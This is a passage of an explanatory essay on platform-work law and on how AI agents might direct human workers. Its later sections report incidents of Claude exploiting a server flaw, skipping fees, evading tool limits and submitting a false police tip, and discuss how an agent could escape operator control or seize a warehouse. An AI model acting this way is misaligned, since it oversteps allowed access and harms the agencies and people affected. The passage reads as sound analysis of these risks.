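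Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had urged the government to produce one and suggested making food-delivery platforms employ their couriers directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracted couriers. The directive requires that people who work through a subcontractor have the same protection as those who deal directly with the platform, but leaves governments to decide how to provide it.

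The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in putting a directive into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a whistle-blower directive. In the meantime, a courier in Berlin can use the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state.

### Employment, cost and flexibility

The most fiercely contested question about the directive has been who counts as an employee. Article 5 presumes that workers are employed if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. But national law determines which facts count. Fortune (2024) describes this as a compromise that left the most important decisions to member states. Eunews (2024) reports that an already weakened text had failed weeks earlier because France opposed it and Germany, Greece and Estonia abstained. Estonia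 was later one of the four countries that met the deadline.

Supporters argue that many platform workers carry the risks of running a business without the freedom. Simet and Bacciarelli cite European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed, and that governments lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions. They also cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, around a third of the French minimum wage.

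Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, reports that Uber has called for national laws that protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer". Another argument for the companies' position is cost. Suppose a courier spends 40 minutes of each hour delivering and 20 waiting. A platform that pays per delivery pays nothing for the waiting, but an employer usually has to pay for it, as well as for sick leave and holidays. A platform that had to employ its couriers would therefore have a reason to raise prices, or to limit how many people can log on during a quiet afternoon. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, a briefing from a law firm that represents employers, expect some countries to have difficulty with the presumption of employment and the rules on automated systems.

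The flexibility is real for some people. Many of DoorDash's couriers deliver for only a few hours a week and would probably not want a fixed shift. The flexibility argument is weaker for someone who works full-time through one app and can't afford to log off. Employment law also allows a company to let its staff choose their hours, though it makes this more expensive.

Spain's experience shows how much these laws depend on enforcement. Its Riders' Law already treated delivery couriers as employees. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react* describes a company that adjusted its operations to avoid the law and faced no penalty for at least a year. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million in unpaid contributions and fines from the delivery company Glovo.

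Employment status matters less for control of the software than one might expect from the debate over it. Under the directive, a courier found to be self-employed still has the right to information about the software and to a human decision on suspension.

### Quotas in American warehouses

Warehouse workers in the United States are already employees, and the laws that protect them from algorithmic management focus on the speed of work. California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since January 2022, was the first. It requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and what may happen if they fall short. Employers can't punish workers for missing a quota they were never told about.

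The law also bans quotas that prevent people from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. The time it takes to walk to the toilet counts too, which matters in a large warehouse. Workers who think a quota has interfered with these rights can ask for their own speed data for the previous 90 days. If the employer disciplines them within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. New York, Minnesota and Washington have passed similar laws.

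In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations of the state's warehouse quota law at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their colleagues. The commissioner considered that kind of comparison exactly what the law was meant to prevent. An employer can put a fixed target, such as 300 items an hour, in writing, but a worker who must avoid being in the slowest 5% can't know the target until the week is over.

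Neither these laws nor the French ruling on Amazon's scanners sets a maximum work speed or stops software from assigning tasks. The ruling mainly limited how long Amazon could keep the data.

### A treaty for platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Particle.news' *ILO Adopts First Binding Global Standards for Gig Workers* (2026).

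Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) explains that the convention covers self-employed people as well as employees. It requires platforms to disclose how automated systems affect work and pay. This requirement could matter most in countries without an equivalent of the EU directive. But the convention binds only countries that ratify it, which must then write it into national law, and the ILO can't enforce it directly.

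### Who placed the order, and why

None of the directive's 32 articles requires a platform to check who placed an order or what it is for. The preamble calls for reliable identity checks on workers, because some couriers rent their accounts to undocumented migrants or minors. California's quota law applies to the pace of work inside the warehouse, regardless of who bought the goods. Human Rights Watch lists the main subjects of the ILO convention as pay, safety, social security, algorithmic management and employment status. Uber's checks on its American customers go beyond anything in these three laws.

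The directive comes closest in a clause of Article 12 on violence and harassment, which requires platforms to take preventive measures, including ways for workers to report problems. A government or court could interpret this as requiring platforms to check customers' identities, which might have helped Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, the driver whom fraudsters sent to a house in Ohio. But the clause protects employees from danger to themselves, so it would not cover a parcel that endangered only the recipient.

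Some of the other rules could help indirectly. A courier who turns down a strange errand has less to fear if software can't close her account by itself. Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another and bars the operator from monitoring it. If several dozen drivers receive orders for the same street, as in Moscow, one of them might ask the others about it before they all arrive, though this would work only if they were in contact at the right moment.

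All of these laws are written for operators that the authorities can find, inspect and fine. Uber has offices, staff and revenue in Europe, so it has reason to take a penalty of €825 million seriously. It is less clear whether the directive would cover RentAHuman. The directive excludes websites that only advertise offers or display the people available. RentAHuman also holds the payment and can settle disputes, but the requester chooses the worker.

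An AI agent that recruited people by email and paid them itself would be even harder to fit under the directive. The directive defines a platform as a "natural or legal person", so if the arrangement counted as a platform, the duties would fall on the person or company behind the agent.

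## What the cases share, and how an autonomous agent would differ

The cases differ most in who sets the goal and how much a requester can ask for. Workers rarely know more than the task itself, and this varies much less between cases.

| Case | Who sets the goal? | What can a requester order? | What does the worker know? | What does refusal cost? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft rides | The operator sets the objective, the passenger sets the trip | A ride or, with Uber, a package delivery | The pick-up point, and often the pay and destination | The fare, and sometimes benefits or access to the app | The driver, the passenger or the operator |
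| DoorDash deliveries | DoorDash, and a customer or a merchant's software | Goods taken from one address to another | The addresses, the pay and perhaps the contents | The fee and a lower acceptance rate | The courier, the merchant or DoorDash |
| Waymo's open doors | DoorDash and Waymo | Closing a car door | The task and whose car it is | Only the pay | The courier, DoorDash or Waymo |
| Amazon warehouses | Amazon | Anything Amazon sells | The item but not the buyer | A lower rate and perhaps discipline | Supervisors and Amazon |
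| False taxi orders in Moscow | The attackers | A taxi ride | A pick-up address | At least the fare | Yandex, once it noticed |
| The package in Ohio | The fraudsters | A package collection | The address and an ordinary-looking errand | At least the fare | The driver or Uber, if either had known about the threats |
| RentAHuman | The requester, who may be an AI agent | Any task the requester can describe | Whatever the requester writes | Only the pay | The worker, RentAHuman or whoever funds the agent |

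### Small jobs from a familiar name

Software has reliably gotten people to act when the tasks were small. The average Amazon picker handles an item in about 15 seconds, and closing a Waymo door takes less time than walking to the car. A worker with a vague doubt about such a task has little reason to investigate.

Workers get their pay soon after each task, or as a regular wage at Amazon, from a company they already deal with. An Uber driver therefore doesn't have to judge whether a passenger will pay. Similarly, scans, photos and location tracking mean the company doesn't have to judge whether each worker is reliable.

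A trusted company's name helps a requester most when the requester has something to hide. Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, the driver killed in Ohio, accepted the job through Uber, as she had accepted others for ten years. She would have had much more reason to be wary if a stranger had phoned and offered her money to collect a package from an old man's house.

RentAHuman is a rough comparison with Uber, because its tasks are also small but it lacks many of Uber's other features. Its workers depend for payment on requesters who are often unknown, and in the site's first weeks requesters filled very few of the places they offered. That fits the idea that prompt pay, automatic checking and a known company account for much of Uber's reach. But RentAHuman was also new and its workers were widely scattered, so the comparison can't show which of these causes mattered.

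### Limits in the channel and limits in the operator

Some constraints on misuse are built into the command channel, so they apply to any requester, human or AI agent. A fixed menu blocks unusual tasks, but not ordinary ones with a harmful purpose. Accounts and payment link each order to somebody, but the link can be weak. The killers of a driver in Seattle had signed up with false details and a prepaid phone. Lists of banned goods include weapons and explosives, but a courier can't see inside a sealed bag. Workers can refuse a task if they notice something wrong. Records of who ordered what rarely prevent a first offence, but they help the police and the operator afterwards.

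Other constraints depend on the operator. Uber, DoorDash and Amazon each set their software's goals and can change them. Courts and regulators can make these companies pay for harm, as the Dutch authority's fine of €825 million shows. The companies also employ people who can cancel orders, close accounts or switch a system off.

An autonomous agent could escape this second set of constraints by recruiting people by email and paying them directly. It would then lose the main advantages of using an operator, which are a large number of workers close at hand and a name they trust. For now, an agent can have wide reach only through an operator that can also stop it. It could avoid that control by accepting much less reach, but RentAHuman's record suggests that this option is not yet very useful.

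### An agent as a customer, and an agent in charge of dispatch

An agent that orders from Uber or DoorDash as a customer faces every constraint a human customer does. It needs an account and money, it can choose only from the menu, and the operator can block it. It has some practical advantages over a person, since it can place orders at any hour, follow many at once and adjust each order based on the results of the last.

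If an operator put an agent in charge of its dispatch system, the position would be quite different.

| Constraint | Agent as a customer | Agent running dispatch for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of tasks | Remains | Remains only if the agent can't change the software |
| Accounts and payment | Remain | Mostly disappear, because the operator supplies the workers and the money |
| Banned goods | Remain | Remain as rules, but the agent might be the one applying them |
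| The worker's refusal | Remains | Remains, but the agent might control the pay and penalties |
| Records | Remain | Remain if the agent can't alter them |
| An objective chosen by people | Limits the dispatch system but not the agent | Limits the agent's goal but not every step towards it |
| Liability | Falls on the operator and whoever is behind the account | Falls on the operator |
| Staff who can halt the system | Remain | Remain if they notice the problem in time |

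In this second situation, the workers' ability to refuse is the constraint that depends least on how the operator has set up its software. But drivers' behaviour in Seattle and California suggests that willingness to refuse depends heavily on the platform's penalties. The staff who could halt the agent might also rely on figures the agent prepared.

None of the operators described here is known to have given an agent this much authority. Amazon's Eluna advises floor managers, and DiDi's neural networks choose only among matches that fixed rules have already approved. But an agent could also gain the authority by breaking into the software. A commenter on Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, imagined a rogue AI taking over an Amazon warehouse and shipping any goods to any address. The commenter wrote that the workers wouldn't notice, because they take items off shelves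 and pack them as the machine directs. The AI would then use fake phone calls to persuade the recipients to assemble swarms of toy robots or drones.

The reader is probably right about the workers, because a false order for a drone would look the same on the screen as a real one. But goods would leave without anyone paying for them, and the scanners would record each item, so the theft would show up in Amazon's accounts unless the AI could also falsify the payment and stock records. The AI could also take only what Amazon had in stock. The second half of the scenario is harder still, because the recipients would have to do unfamiliar work for a stranger on the phone, without pay or a known employer.

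### Scoring a match and choosing a step

Lyft's matching software can only match drivers with people who have already asked for a ride. Its designers know the possible pairings, even if they can't predict which ones it will make.

Suppose an operator instead told an autonomous agent to reduce waiting times downtown and gave it access to the company's computers. The agent might raise pay there or message drivers about the demand. It might also place false ride requests to draw drivers in and cancel them once the cars arrived. This would reduce waiting times with the same method that blocked a road in Moscow. An engineer could forbid false requests, but only after thinking of them, and the agent might find another method that nobody had forbidden.

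Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes real cases in which Claude took unintended actions on other organisations' websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

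Most of the incidents involving Claude were what Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A dispatch system that can't find a driver leaves the passenger waiting. An agent with the same problem might look for another way to get a car, which is useful if the method is acceptable but otherwise a serious risk.

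Payment is one of the constraints on ordering a courier, but a fee limits an agent only if the software enforces it. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a workaround in which Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Uber's payment system is presumably better protected than that database was.

The false police tip in Philadelphia had a different cause. On 18 July 2026, a test required Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything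 destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

A program using DoorDash's API can take only the actions the API lists. Claude's instructions instead listed what it must not do, which left open anything their writers had overlooked. The bans on accounts and purchases would have ruled out ordering a taxi, but sending a tip to the police requires neither an account nor a purchase. Constraints on command channels have this gap more generally, because public services send people out in response to free messages from strangers. If a detective had believed the tip, officers might have spent hours on it.

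The tip never reached a detective. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and Fortune reports that they found it in the website's records, labelled as spam. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though the delay was nearly 12 weeks if counted to the day Anthropic told them.

Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that began in July. It started with cybersecurity tests and severe incidents, and only later looked for milder ones like this. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says its new tools blocked every case in the report, and it is changing Claude's training. An operator can halt a system once it knows about a problem, but an errand through Uber can be over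 in half an hour, so a review weeks later would come too late to prevent it.

The report doesn't establish how often Claude behaves this way. Rijo points out that it doesn't give the number of incidents or transcripts, or the share of runs affected. The cases also look like bad ways of doing an assigned task rather than parts of a long-term plan. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July, when its models hacked into three other organisations during testing. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Chan quotes a commentator, Gan, who said nobody should be surprised when an AI that is free to choose its methods meets a goal in ways its makers never intended.

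### Whether directing people could multiply output

An agent that can get a package moved is still far from having power on the scale that worries Amodei. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much more people could produce if AI directed them. It describes three stages of very rapid industrial growth. AI first directs human workers, then robot factories build more robots without human labour, and finally tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. The first stage could begin before the others because it needs better AI but not better robots.

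In this stage, workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just a phone, and AI would watch what they did and advise them as they worked. It would also use the data to improve whole factories and to coordinate many people on complicated projects. Amazon's scanners already do a little of this, though they record the result of each movement more than the movement itself.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that total physical output might rise about tenfold:

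| Factor | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Office workers move into manual jobs once AI can do their old ones |
| Total | About 10 times | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they give as about 10 |

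The first factor comes from studies of how much output varies between workers. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Three standard deviations would give 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the average, and a similar study gives 1.9. For firms, they use two standard deviations because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but not its machinery. This gives an increase of between 1.7 and 3.7 times. They have no data for the third factor, but judge that it "could easily be another 2X".

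Because the factors are multiplied, the estimate is sensitive to each one. The lower figures for workers and firms give 1.6 × 1.7, or about 2.7 times current output, before anyone changes jobs. The higher figures give 1.9 × 3.7, or about 7 times, and doubling the workforce would raise that to 14. The factors may also overlap, since a firm can be unusually productive because it employs unusually good workers. In that case, the estimate counts some of the gain twice.

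Someone three standard deviations above the mean is roughly the best worker in 700, and part of their advantage may be strength, stamina or long practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Amazon's average picker already exceeded the limit that the company's own researchers proposed to protect workers' backs, and doubling that average would mean a pick about every seven seconds, all day. AI direction would probably help more in badly organised workplaces, where people spend much of the day waiting for materials or redoing work.

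The measured gains from better dispatch software have been much smaller. GenMatch increased completed trips at DiDi by less than 5%, and Alibaba's adjusted instructions cut packing time by less than 5%. Software already ran both workplaces, so these results don't rule out a larger gain elsewhere, but they don't support a tenfold one.

A doubled workforce would also need more tools, vehicles and materials. Ten times as many deliveries would require far more goods, and twice as many people in a warehouse might mostly get in each other's way. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and are uncertain about the size of each gain. They also expect human adaptability and regulation to affect how quickly this could happen.

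A reader commenting on *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, raised a further difficulty. Even a very capable AI would have to find out what people are willing to do and for how much pay, and it couldn't work this out just from knowing how to do the job. DoorDash's peak-pay experiment suggests that this is manageable for familiar work, because the company could vary pay by a dollar and count how many couriers turned out. It would be harder for work that nobody had done before.

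Even if the estimate were correct, it wouldn't settle who benefits or who is in charge. If governments and companies kept control of the AI, a large rise in output would make their countries richer without giving the AI any power of its own. Davidson and Hadshar think faster industrial growth could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, but an AI would still have to gain that control.

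### How long AI would need people

Munkittrick argued that an AI which destroyed its human helpers would destroy its own power supply. This remains true as long as AI can't run power stations, mines and chip factories by itself. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI. They discuss when there might be "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI with enough robots, factories and mines to maintain itself and keep growing if every human died.

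Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet, more because of their poor software than because of their bodies, so better AI could make them useful quickly. She also expects companies to train AI on the physical tasks that hold up chip production, because automating them would be very profitable. Lee is more doubtful about the bodies. A human hand can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that breaks down every week may never pay for itself. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't done so.

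Lee also expects know-how to be a problem. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AI might by then have learned those skills in training, or be intelligent enough to recover them by trial and error.

Lee accepts that AI could become very capable and still lack suitable bodies, so recent progress in software doesn't settle the argument. Ten years is possible if better AI quickly makes robots useful, but the forecast also depends on factories, repairs and raw materials, where progress is usually slower. Cotra's other route, in which very intelligent AI develops tiny self-replicating machines, might avoid those delays, but nobody has shown that it would work.

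For dispatch, the earlier stage, when AI would still need human workers, matters more. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces, with AI directing everything they did to keep its machines running. Lee agreed that AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people cost-effectively. But he thought it would take tens of millions of workers, because people would be needed on site at places spread across the world, such as a mine in Chile, telephone poles and crawl spaces. He also doubted that the workers would put up with it.

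### Willing workers as a check

If AI needs millions of people to do anything large, it is limited by what they are willing to do. A reply in the comments at Understanding AI, apparently by Lee, applies this to an AI with a trillion dollars that wants to build an army. A large factory needs a permit in most of the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory will make. Skilled recruits would realize they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. Building on a remote island would require ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment.

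This argument is strong for plans of that size. The Moscow attack needed several dozen drivers for a morning, while an army would need a large number of workers, many of them skilled, for years. People who work together for that long can compare what they know. Police, tax officials and suppliers would also have many chances to ask questions.

The more workers a plan involves, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recognising and reporting the plan, independently of the others. With 50 workers, the chance that nobody reports it is about 95% (0.999⁵⁰). With 1,000 workers it is about 37%, and with 10,000 it is below 0.01%.

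But dividing the work into smaller, more ordinary pieces lowers each person's chance of recognising the plan. If that chance fell to 1 in 100,000, even 10,000 workers would leave about a 90% chance that nobody reported anything. The check therefore depends on both the number of workers and how much of the plan each can see. Deliveries are easy to divide into pieces that reveal almost nothing, but building a weapons factory probably isn't, because the engineers who fit the parts together need to know what they are making.

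An AI might not have to hide the work. People build weapons openly for governments and companies they consider legitimate. If one of these organisations let an AI system run its production and supply, the workers would have permits, a known employer and a purpose they accepted. They would have nothing to report unless the AI later changed that purpose. The people with authority over the AI would then be a more important check than the workers' willingness to follow its instructions. In the comments at Understanding AI, the same writer concedes that putting AI in charge of everything would be dangerous, and recommends keeping it away from weapons and other key infrastructure.

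Workers may also keep going when they do object. Chinese delivery riders met deadlines they resented, although the deadlines mainly endangered the riders themselves. When a plan needs only drivers, a job that one driver refuses can go to another, whereas specialists who refuse are hard to replace in a plan that needs thousands of them.

The check would weaken further as machines took over more of the work. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra argues, a small group that AI had coerced, or that wanted to help it, could be enough to sustain it. She wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, from mines to power stations, and track how many people it still needs.
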